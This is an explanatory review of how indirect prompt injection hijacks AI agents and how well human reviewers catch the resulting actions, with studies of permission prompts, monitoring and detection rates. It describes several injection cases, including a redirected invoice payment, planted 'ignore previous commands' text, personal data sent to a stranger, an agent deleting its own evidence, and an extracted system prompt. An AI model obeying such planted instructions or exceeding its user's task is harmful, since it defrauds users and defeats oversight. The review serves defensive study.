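# Human oversight of AI agents after exposure to untrusted input

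## How untrusted content changes an agent's actions and where a person can intervene

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools such as a web browser, a command shell or an email account. People use agents to book travel, write and run code, answer mail and keep accounts. These tasks require an agent to read a lot of untrusted content, meaning text, images or data that someone other than its user or operator could have written. A stranger can change what the agent does next by planting the right words in that content. One common safeguard is a reviewer, a person who approves, watches or checks the agent's actions. How well a reviewer protects against such changes depends on what they see and when they see it.

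### The agent's loop

An agent works in a loop. It reads the current state of its task, chooses the next step and issues a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to execute a single action. The software runs the call and returns a result, which the agent reads before choosing again.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes this loop as a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). The user sets the agent's goal g and constraints c. At each step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ from the software, updates its internal state hₜ and emits an action aₜ. No single party controls oₜ. The paper points out that one stream of observations can mix the user's intent with ordinary interface text, retrieved documents and attacker-controlled tool output. A language model processes all of it together and cannot reliably tell which words carry the user's authority.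 Because hₜ carries over from step to step, a sentence the agent read at step 3 can still influence the payment it proposes at step 30.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in untrusted content to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. The attacker does not need to interact with the agent directly. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a public explainer, compares the technique to phishing. An agent is hijacked when it acts on planted instructions or planted false data. It may look much as it did before from the outside. It still reads, decides and calls tools, with every permission its user granted.

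### An invoice with new bank details

For example, a company might let an AI assistant handle its supplier invoices. The assistant reads the accounts mailbox, matches each invoice to an order and pays through the company's bank. A finance employee tells it to pay whatever falls due this week. One invoice, from a packaging supplier the company has used for years, is for 4,800 dollars, the correct price for goods the company received. But an attacker with access to the supplier's email has added a two-line note near the foot of the page that the supplier has changed banks and payment should go to the account below. The assistant reads the note and proposes to pay the 4,800 dollars to the new account.

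The employee now gets a permission prompt, a request to allow or deny one proposed action before it runs. It shows the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and an account number. Nearly everything the employee is likely to check is correct. A careful employee might open the invoice and compare, but the account numbers will match because the assistant copied the number from that same invoice. The payment would look suspicious if the employee knew that the number came from an emailed document and that the company's own supplier record holds a different one. The first of these facts is an example of provenance, the record of which source a piece of data or an instruction came from, and without it this payment looks like all the others that week.

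*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for testing defences against injection, includes a similar case. A user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, and an attacker has planted text in the bill to redirect the money to their own account. In the crude version, the planted text is a block addressed to the AI assistant and signed with the user's name, with an instruction to make a transfer before doing anything else. A filter called PIGuard scores each sentence of the bill and removes that block, which leaves the agent nothing harmful to act on. The two lines on the packaging invoice would give such a filter much less evidence of an attack, because honest suppliers announce a change of bank in the same words.

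### Why the model's own defences leave a remainder

Developers train their models to ignore planted instructions, and the training helps. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports tests of a browser agent on 31 injection scenarios that had worked on earlier versions of the model. The model was susceptible in 62% of them with no mitigations, 47% with a warning in its prompt, and 23% with all model-level mitigations. Reviewers judged only one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and a separate monitor caught it.

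Six months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported that the resistance of Operator's successor varied a good deal with the attack. The model resisted 99.5% of synthetic attempts in a text browser and 95% of attempts based on red-team findings in a visual browser (red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults). Resistance fell to 78% when the attack tried to extract data already in the conversation, and to 67% when the agent would have had to fetch the data first. These numbers are a poor guide to current systems, because the tests covered the model without the monitors and confirmations around it and the model is now more than a year old. The spread among them is more informative. It shows that a high score on one family of attacks is weak evidence of resistance to another.

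OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories, more than blunt commands. Filters that sort incoming text into malicious and benign usually miss fully developed attacks of this sort, because catching them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. For example, no one can tell from the invoice alone whether the supplier really changed banks.

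OpenAI concludes that a system should limit the damage when some attacks succeed. It borrows an analysis from older security engineering, in which an attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong hands). If an agent pays an emailed invoice, the invoice is the source and the bank transfer is the sink. Human review usually comes just before the sink, and vendors say fairly openly that they rely on it to manage part of the risk. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the help page for its current browser agent, concedes that the safeguards do not eliminate every risk and tells users to review sensitive steps and important results.

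### Where a person can intervene

A person can first intervene when the agent proposes a plan. In one version of Claude in Chrome, a browser agent from the AI developer Anthropic, the agent drafts a plan from the user's request, naming the websites it will visit and the approach it will take. Once the user approves, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the agent works on its own within that plan and asks again before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. The user can review the intended work before the agent reads any untrusted content, but the plan lacks whatever the agent has yet to read. *IPIGuard* (2025), a research defence that has the agent fix its sequence of tool calls in advance, gives an example in which the plan for a price adjustment task lists a call to fetch recent transactions and then a call to send money, with the recipient and amount both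 marked unknown. Similarly, the finance employee who approves "pay this week's invoices" can confirm from the plan that a payment to the packaging supplier is legitimate, but cannot check the account number.

A person can intervene later by approving individual actions once their details are known. OpenAI introduced these approvals, which it calls confirmations, with Operator, initially more to catch the model's own mistakes than to stop attackers. In a trial of 100 ordinary tasks, the model without safeguards made 13 errors, five of them hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient. OpenAI therefore trained the model to stop and ask before taking actions with outside effects. On 607 tasks that called for a confirmation, the model asked 92% of the time on average. For Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported 91% overall and 100% for completing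 financial transactions.

Those percentages measure how often the model asks for confirmation, not how often users notice a problem when asked, which is the harder question. The design also relies on the model to decide whether to ask, even though planted text may already have influenced it. The timing of the request also matters. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, reproduced Operator's instructions, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger had extracted. The model was instructed to ask for confirmation before the final step of a task with external side effects, but not at intermediate steps. A user asked to approve a payment therefore had to work out for themselves what the model had read beforehand.

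Current products still ask users to confirm some actions, though users can often choose how many confirmations they receive. The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's current product for longer tasks, asks in the chat before it makes a payment or takes other steps that are hard to reverse. OpenAI lists reconciling invoices among its possible uses. When ChatGPT acts through a connected app such as an email account, it may show an approval card. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says the card covers the app and the proposed action, but doesn't mention the card showing where the values in the action came from. Users can also allow low-risk actions without a prompt. Work, an agent from the French developer Mistral AI, asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, according to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*.

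Anthropic has moved toward fewer prompts. Claude in Chrome has a manual mode that prompts the user for each action, but its newer side panel defaults to a mode in which an automated reviewer (a model or classifier that allows, blocks or escalates actions) checks each step and asks the user only when needed. The product also bars purchases and financial transactions, so the 4,800-dollar payment should never reach a prompt there. Fewer prompts may be a sensible response to approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize prompts less as they answer more of them.

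A person can also watch the agent live, and OpenAI designed Watch Mode to make sure someone did. On sensitive sites such as email, Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page, and resumed when they came back. ChatGPT agent kept this rule and applied it for the rest of the task once the agent had entered a sensitive context. In Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, the user had to keep the tab active. Watching shows the reviewer the order of events, which a prompt leaves out. An employee watching the invoice run could see the assistant open the attachment and then type the number from it into the bank's form. But a user can keep a tab active without paying attention to it.

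Watch Mode is now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* says the product is no longer available, and OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave August 9, 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working. The cloud browser, by contrast, keeps working after the user leaves the conversation or shuts the computer, and pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Users can follow its progress and take over the browser, but the help page doesn't mention any requirement to watch.

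The remaining chances to intervene come after the agent has acted. A reviewer who checks the result sees what the agent reports, such as the number of invoices paid and their total. For a bank transfer, this check comes late, though perhaps early enough to call the bank. For research, the result is the whole product, so this check may be the only chance to intervene.

Auditing logs comes later still, and its value depends on what the logs record. For connected apps, OpenAI records all app calls in compliance logs that organisations can inspect. For ChatGPT agent, the logs available to business customers included the conversation but not individual actions, such as the use of the virtual computer. An auditor could have seen that somebody asked for the invoices to be paid, but not the account number that the agent typed. When calls are logged, an audit can reveal patterns that no single prompt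 would, such as three suppliers moving to the same new account within a month.

### What the reviewer may face

An anomalous action is a proposed action that the user's task does not call for, or that the user would reject if they understood it. Some anomalous actions are much easier to recognise than others.

The easiest case for a person to recognize is an action plainly outside the task. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) calls the technique behind it action switching. In one example, a user asks an agent to verify a refund and move that amount to savings, but a planted instruction to ignore previous commands leads the agent to pay a bill instead. If the invoice assistant had proposed to forward the whole mailbox to an unknown address, the finance employee could have refused just by remembering the task, without looking anything up.

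A plausible action with one altered detail, such as the redirected payment, is harder to catch. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* describes a similar case, which it calls parameter manipulation. A user asks the agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. The agent picks the right tool and colleague, but a false "Correction" entry in the data has changed the total, so it sends the wrong amount. To catch this, a reviewer needs to check the total against another source that the attacker could not write to.

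Sometimes an agent causes harm through a sequence of steps that each look harmless. OpenAI reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email reads like a routine follow-up about a restructuring and instructs the assistant to find an employee's name and address in another message and submit them to a "compliance validation system". Looking up a colleague and filing something with compliance are both normal office work, but here they send personal data to a stranger. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

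*CoDeL* (2026) describes a subtler attack that mixes planted text into a real notice of a rent increase. The notice's original instruction, to raise a standing order to 1,350 euros, stays intact, and the agent carries it out first. A planted correction to one date then makes a separate transfer of 50 euros look like a payment of arrears. A detector that treats the notice as trusted and checks each step separately would miss this theft, because both steps look like ordinary banking operations.

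The invoice attack becomes much more dangerous if the planted lines ask the assistant only to update the supplier's record with the new bank details. This clerical change moves no money, so it may not trigger an approval prompt. A week later, the assistant proposes to pay 4,800 dollars to the account on file. Comparing the payment with the supplier record would have exposed the original attack, but now the employee finds that they match because the record has already been changed.

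Finally, the agent may take no visible action and only return a tainted answer. OpenAI gives the example of an apartment listing with hidden text that gets the agent to recommend the apartment regardless of what the user wanted. In the finance office, the employee might ask whether any of this month's invoices look suspicious, and planted text might lead the assistant to answer that none do. No permission prompt appears because the agent isn't taking an action that needs approval. A person can find the problem only by checking the original documents, and even that may fail if the planted text is invisible on the page.

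### Basic measures, and how often injections occur

Three quantities describe how well a reviewer does. Prevalence is the share of all actions that are anomalous. The detection rate is the share of anomalous actions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate actions that the reviewer or an automated check stops or flags.

Suppose the assistant proposes 2,000 payments in a month, attackers have redirected four of them, and the employee reviews all 2,000. The prevalence of redirected payments is 0.2%. If the employee stops three of the four, the detection rate is 75%. If the employee also stops 20 of the 1,996 legitimate payments, the false-alarm rate is only about 1%, but 20 of the 23 stopped payments are legitimate. The detection rate excludes redirected payments that the agent makes without asking permission, so anyone judging a review process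 also needs to know how many consequential actions bypass review. It also excludes tainted answers, because they involve no proposed action to stop.

Figures on how common prompt injection is in working deployments are scarce, but researchers have searched the public web for planted text. In April 2026 Google published a study of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its analysts searched for known phrases such as "if you are an AI", had Google's Gemini model classify the candidates, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial hits were harmless, many of them articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to make assistants promote a business, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. Google also found a small number meant to steal data and several meant to delete files, mostly of low sophistication.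 It gave no overall count, but detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1.2 billion web addresses and validated about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one affected page per 100,000 addresses. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser never displays, so a person watching the agent's browser would not see them. In 5,200 controlled trials with 13 models, the highest rate of compliance with injected instructions was 8%, among smaller models reading plain text.

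The figure of one in 100,000 is not an estimate of the prevalence a finance team should expect, because these studies looked at public pages, where planted text waits for any agent that visits. An attacker who wants 4,800 dollars from a particular company will write to its accounts mailbox, which no crawler visits. Google's search also began from telltale phrases, and a polite notice of new bank details contains none of them. The studies do show that people are already planting instructions for machines and that most of the attempts are still clumsy. To find the rate in its own mailbox, a company would have to look at its own payments.

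## How many harmful actions people stop at an approval prompt

Two experiments from August 2026 measured how often people stop a bad action at a permission prompt. In one, paid testers stopped about 14% of dangerous commands. In the other, people without software backgrounds stopped about 60% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. The rates differ too much for either to serve as a general detection rate, so interpreting either one requires knowing how the experiment was run.

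### Anthropic's swapped command

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for a developer. In its manual mode, the developer gets a permission prompt before a command runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how people handle those prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

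Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. The 95% interval calculated from those counts is about 11.6% to 15.8%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Approval fatigue may well explain much of this drop. But Anthropic doesn't say that it randomized session length or the position of the swapped prompt. Testers who approve commands without reading them get through more prompts, so those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been less careful from the start. A long run of prompts also can't explain why testers missed roughly five in six dangerous commands early in a session.

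Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish an unflattering figure for human review, since it reported the experiment in its announcement that an automated reviewer would replace most permission prompts by default. That doesn't make the count wrong, but Anthropic designed the comparison, and the announcement doesn't list the commands. Who the testers were is also a little unclear. They are "paid professional testers" in the text but "paid developers" in the chart caption that Willison (2026) quotes.

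The setting probably made people less careful than they would be at work. They were not in their own codebases, so a deleted directory or a leaked password would not have affected them, and some may have assumed (correctly) that nothing in a study environment could hurt them. But the dangerous command may also have been easier to spot than a real attack. It didn't come from an injection and presumably had little to do with what the agent had just been doing, whereas a hijacked agent would reach its command through a series of related steps and might offer a reason for it. These biases run in opposite directions, and the experiment gives no way to judge the size of either.

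Each tester also faced only one dangerous command, so it is unclear whether one tester in seven is reliably vigilant or every tester has a one-in-seven chance of noticing. The difference matters to an organisation choosing its reviewers. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate. If the testers denied ordinary commands as often as the dangerous one, the 143 refusals would not be evidence that they could tell the two apart.

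### Yan's simulated day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 US residents recruited through an online testing platform, excluding anyone who worked in the software industry. Each participant supervised an everyday assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, from morning email to an airport trip and evening tidying up. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were what Yan calls overreach, plausible extras that nobody had asked for, such as adding travel insurance or reading the user's bank transactions to help with a budget. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

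Participants worked under one of three arrangements. In the per-action group (34 people), the assistant asked before all 18 actions. In the model-gated group (44 people), a language model had judged the actions beforehand, so eight ran automatically and the assistant asked the participant about the other ten. In the standing-rules group (35 people), participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

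The per-action group stopped 59.6% of the overreach and let through 94.1% of the necessary actions. The model-gated group stopped 53.9% and let through 96.9%. The standing-rules group stopped only about 40%. After statistical adjustment, its rate was 20 percentage points below the per-action group's, with a 95% interval of 8 to 32 points. It was also 14.5 points below the model-gated group's, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

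In the model-gated group, the model sent participants all seven overreach actions for approval and only three of the eleven necessary ones, so seven of the ten prompts concerned overreach. Participants still approved 46% of the overreach actions, even though Yan had told them that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of.

Approval depended heavily on the action:

| Overreach action | Approved, per-action group | Approved, model-gated group | Approved, standing-rules group (when prompted) |
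|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

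Many people would be glad for an assistant to call the airport, so approving that action is not clearly a mistake. Excluding it raises the per-action group's detection rate to about 68% (calculated from Yan's counts). Yan scored actions by whether the task required them, not by whether the participant would have wanted them, so the 40% of overreaching actions that this group approved includes some that people missed and some that they didn't mind.

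Preference can't explain all of the approvals, though. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle similar cases. In the standing-rules group, 56 of the overreach prompts matched something the participant had said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. Yan could not tell whether they had reconsidered or had just not connected the prompt with their earlier answer.

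Standing rules should spare people from deciding in the moment, but an "ask" rule leaves the decision to a prompt. Of the 140 rules that participants set, 114 were "ask", 16 "never" and 10 "allow". As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions triggered permission prompts, and participants approved two thirds of them. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's explicit approval. The drawback of "ask" was clearest for private data. Every private-data action in the script was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them all without blocking any legitimate action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't have known in advance that all these actions would be overreach, and "ask" probably looked like the cautious choice.

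It is unclear why this group approved so many actions when prompted. People with firm objections to a category could block it outright, so the remaining prompts went to people more willing to approve. This selection would raise the approval rate at prompts, but it doesn't explain the group's lower overall detection rate, which includes the automatic blocks.

Yan preregistered the study, but assignment to groups was only partly random. Late in recruitment, Yan sent all new participants to the standing-rules group to increase its size. The main result was similar in the 94 people from the initial randomised sample. The study had no formal ethics review, because Yan had no access to an institutional board. No real money or accounts were at stake. The biggest limitation for prompt injection is that the study had no attacker. The assistant was scripted to overstep while trying to help, and nobody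 had designed its actions to slip past a reviewer.

### Sensitivity and bias

A reviewer who denies everything has a detection rate of 100%, so the detection rate alone is a poor measure of skill. Signal detection theory separately measures how well a reviewer distinguishes harmful actions from legitimate ones and how readily they deny actions in general. In this model, each action arouses some suspicion. Harmful actions arouse more on average than legitimate ones, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer stops any action that arouses suspicion above a threshold.

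Let H be the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses the theory to study when language models act, gives the standard formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance, in standard deviations, between the reviewer's average suspicion of anomalous actions and of legitimate ones. When d' is zero, the reviewer can't tell the two apart. Bias, c, is the position of the reviewer's threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. When the decision is whether to stop an action, a positive c means the reviewer leans towards approving it. Both formulas assume suspicion varies by the same amount for anomalous and legitimate actions.

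Participants in Yan's per-action group denied 59.6% of overreaching actions (H = 0.596) and 5.9% of necessary ones (F = 0.059). With z(H) at about 0.24 and z(F) at about −1.56, d' is about 1.8 and c is about 0.66. Yan does not report these values, which are calculated here from group means, and pooling people with different thresholds tends to understate d'. The values suggest that participants could tell overreach from necessary actions fairly well but leaned towards approving. With the same d' and a neutral threshold, they would have stopped about 82% of the overreach and 18% of the necessary actions.

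A lean towards approving can be reasonable. The finance office handles 2,000 payments a month, and attackers redirect four of them. If its employee had the same sensitivity as Yan's participants, moving to the neutral threshold would catch about one more redirected payment a month and stop about 250 more legitimate ones.

The value of d' also depends on which legitimate actions the reviewer sees. Only three necessary actions reached the model-gated group, a ride booking and two deletions, and the group denied about 11% of them. Its d' was about 1.3. Some of the per-action group's apparent skill probably came from prompts that hardly anyone would refuse, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations.

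We can't calculate d' for Anthropic's experiment because F is missing. If testers denied 3% of ordinary commands, as Claude Code users do in practice, d' would be about 0.8. If they denied 0.1%, it would be about 2.0, higher than for Yan's per-action group, and the low detection rate would mostly reflect a habit of approving. Reviewers who can't recognise a dangerous command need better information or training, but those who can and approve it anyway need a reason to stop and read.

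Measuring both rates can show whether a remedy makes people better at telling the two kinds of case apart or just more suspicious. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) tested analysts before and after a training session. Their d' rose by 0.36, while the small shift in c was not statistically significant. The training seems to have made them better at telling real images from AI-generated ones.

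### Injected instructions in a scripted workflow

In a later experiment that included the effects of prompt injection, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each. Half of the proposed actions were malicious. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an external auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

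Twenty of the volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. They stopped 45.0% of the malicious actions and 8.3% of the benign ones. The same calculation gives a d' of about 1.3 and a c of about 0.75, so these volunteers also leaned towards approving. The other volunteers saw more detail and approved fewer malicious actions.

The conventional prompt left out the user's original restriction and the agent's earlier steps, which these reviewers needed to judge a case like report.csv. Real prompts can leave out the same information, so this result may be more relevant to real injections than Yan's. But the study had only 20 volunteers per interface, drawn from social media communities, and Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. The injection was also part of a fixed script, so the planted text did not have to succeed against a working agent.

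### Why the detection rates differ

An informal browser game helps explain the gap between Anthropic's result and Yan's. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some are threats. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players made 409,000 decisions over more than 40,000 plays. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players caught roughly two thirds of them.

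| Study and group | Share of prompts that were bad | Bad actions stopped | Legitimate actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, per-action group | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Yan, model-gated group | 70% | 53.9% | About 11% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| scalex.dev, game players | About 34% | About 66% | No overall figure |

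The game suggests that people can judge technical commands. Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete everything on the machine. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, approved 86% of commands that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous. The two sets of commands may differ, but much of the gap probably comes from what people expected. The players were looking for threats and had nothing else to do, whereas the testers believed they were in a coding study.

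The players also blocked harmless actions, including a change to a package-registry setting (59% of the time) and the routine deletion of a build folder (45%). Their higher detection rate must therefore partly reflect a lower threshold for saying no. The data also come from a game with self-selected players and penalties for mistakes, so they can support only a rough comparison.

Wording made a large difference within the game. The command that players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project under the name "analyze". They approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside address. Yan's prompts stated the consequence in plain words, such as "Read your private messages". That may have helped Yan's participants, but no experiment has tested the same actions with both kinds of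 wording.

The number of prompts probably accounts for some of the gap. Yan's participants answered at most 18, while some of Anthropic's testers had answered 50 or more before the dangerous one appeared. But even the testers' early detection rate of 17% was far below the 59.6% in Yan's per-action group.

The effect of the share of bad actions is harder to assess. Someone who sees several odd requests in a few minutes may start to look out for more, and Anthropic's testers saw only one. In Yan's study, the group with the higher share of overreach among its prompts did not stop more of it. But both shares were so high that we can infer little from this comparison about jobs in which bad actions are rare. Hossain and colleagues call for studies that vary the share.

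The effect of expertise is also untested. Yan excluded software workers and Anthropic recruited testers or developers, but the two groups did tasks too different for a comparison to show whether technical knowledge helps. No one has compared reviewers whose only job is to approve actions with reviewers who are interrupted by prompts during other work. I expect that difference to matter a great deal.

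For now, a team's best option is to start from the study that most resembles its own situation. Anthropic's figure better fits developers who approve commands mid-project, and Yan's better fits someone who confirms a few plainly worded actions. Both probably overstate how often people would stop the redirected invoice payment, because Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants could see the objectionable action in the prompt, while nothing in the finance employee's prompt looks out of place.

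### Real injections before a permission prompt

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people allow or deny the resulting action when planted text hijacks a working agent. The nearest attack study is probably *Are You Sure?* (2026), which measured whether 303 participants dealing with a compromised agent noticed the deception, not whether they blocked an action at a prompt. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people oversee OpenAI's Operator on websites with manipulative designs. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* tested 39 people and six agents on web pages that contained planted instructions, but it also did not test approval prompts.

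Other studies cover permissions that people grant before or during a task. In *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), 20 participants chose tool servers (programs that give an agent new abilities) for a travel-planning agent from a list of 13 that included 4 malicious ones. They were deciding what to install, before the agent had proposed any action.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a study in which 205 people decided which personal data a simulated assistant could use. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* (2025) reports that about 90% of them shared data the task did not need in at least some scenarios. When the assistant asked for data that didn't belong in the scenario, the share of people who granted permanent permission ("share always") fell from about 83% to 74%. The assistant's errors were part of the study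 design, so these results are also weak evidence of how people would respond to an attacker who chooses a request because it looks reasonable.

Some studies replace the human reviewer. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) gives its approval requests to language models, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires. These methods can compare designs cheaply, but they can't measure how often people detect harmful actions.

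A direct test seems feasible. Researchers could record a successful hijack in a sandboxed mailbox and replay it to each participant. Everyone would then see the same altered payment among the same legitimate ones, along with any explanation the agent gave. Counting the legitimate payments that participants stop would also give the false-alarm rate, which Anthropic's experiment lacks.

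## What people notice when they watch an agent or read its results

Between permission prompts, an agent keeps working while its user either watches or waits for the result. Four studies are relevant to how much people notice in these conditions, but only one had people work with agents compromised by an attack.

### Working with a compromised agent

For *Are You Sure?*, researchers built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab and recruited 303 people through an online research platform. Most participants used AI tools frequently or every day, and about two in five worked in IT or another technical field. In a session of about 40 minutes, each participant worked with an agent on three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. The researchers set up every task to make the agent go wrong, usually with planted text. This worked 98.9% of the time in earlier trials with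 the same model, so nearly everyone should have received faulty work.

Some of the faults were much easier to see than others. Hidden text in a job advert made the agent write "Universität" instead of "University" in a cover letter. A hidden layer in one candidate's CV inflated their qualifications. In a travel task, the description of one ride company's tool contained an instruction for the agent to add ten dollars to a competitor's fare. In the email task, a message from the attacker got the agent to collect personal details from other emails, send them off, and delete the request and its own reply.

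Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Both "yes" and "unsure" counted as noticing. People who had seen only a one-time disclaimer at the start noticed something in 8.6% of cases and correctly described the attack in 2.7%.

The paper describes these percentages as shares of participants, but they appear to be shares of completed tasks. It also gives two sets of group sizes. The text describes random assignment to three groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, each with a different kind of warning, while the results table lists 183, 60 and 60. With three tasks per person, the table's sizes reproduce the published percentages (47 of 549 for the disclaimer group) and the overall rate of 14.1%, but the text's sizes do not. The disclaimer group was therefore probably about three times as large as each of the others.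 The paper doesn't explain why, so it is unclear how people ended up in each group, which makes the comparison between warnings less trustworthy. Counted by person, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something in at least one task.

These figures count people who said they had noticed something, whether or not they blocked it. Someone who found a fare odd and chose the ride anyway would be included, so the 8.6% isn't directly comparable to the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers who stopped a dangerous command. HAT-Lab also had no tasks without an attack, so we don't know how often people would call an agent's work questionable when nothing was wrong. Only about 15 of the 47 reports in the disclaimer group described the attack correctly, and some of the others may have been complaints about something else.

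In some tasks, even a careful reader would have seen little sign of a problem. A fare comparison looks the same whether or not one price is ten dollars too high, so a participant would have had to look up the competitor's fare elsewhere. The finance employee with the redirected invoice has the same problem. In the email attack, the agent had deleted the evidence. Low detection rates in these tasks probably reflect what was on the screen as much as how carefully people read it.

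### What the warnings changed

HAT-Lab's second group saw a small icon and a reminder beside every reply from the agent, and noticed something in 20.0% of cases. In the third group, a dialog interrupted participants when the agent produced suspicious output, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing. This group noticed something in 25.0% of cases and correctly described the attack in 17.2%.

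The alert did best on this measure, but in three quarters of cases people still reported nothing unusual. The paper doesn't explain how the system decided that an output was suspicious. Because every task contained a fault, an alert could hardly be wrong. A detector in real use would also interrupt people over legitimate actions, and they might soon learn to dismiss its alerts.

The alert's benefit also depended on the task. Noticing rose from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search with invented citations, but only from 7.9% to 15% for the travel task and from 9.3% to 15% for email. The alert group probably had about 20 people per task, so 15% would be about three people. The researchers' explanation is that an interruption helps when checking is easy. Looking over a letter takes seconds, while checking a travel option or an email's authenticity takes more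 effort. It probably also mattered whether participants had anything to check against.

The disclaimer was close to useless as a warning, since only 24% of the people who got it said they had noticed it. Reminders and alerts were more visible, but participants who saw one and still missed the attack often said they trusted AI systems more afterwards. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them.

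The paper also proposes HAT-Lab as a training tool, on the grounds that people learn more from a simulated attack than from a general warning. In the reminder and alert groups, over 90% of those who had noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future. They said this at the end of the session, and the researchers did not test them again, so the result does not show that they would catch another attack.

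### Defects that pass the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded what people did as well as what they said. The researchers asked 36 people who knew some Python to build six small functions with a coding agent. Two of the agent's solutions were correct. Two failed the supplied tests, so participants had to repair them before moving on. The other two had silent defects, meaning the code passed the tests but broke one of the stated requirements. The researchers had told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality. They planted the silent defects as ordinary bugs, and the scenario did not include an attacker.

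Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied widely by task. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes. An attacker who could choose what to plant would choose something like the timetable defect, so the 39% average is a poor estimate of how often people would catch sabotage.

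In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the supplied tests. In 23 of those, the checking was generic, such as rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to check its own work, neither of which was likely to expose the billing defect. A test with one charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should come to zero.

Participants tested something that the requirements made risky in 40 cases, and the result exposed the defect in 35 of them. In five cases, the participant produced that evidence but did not recognise what it meant.

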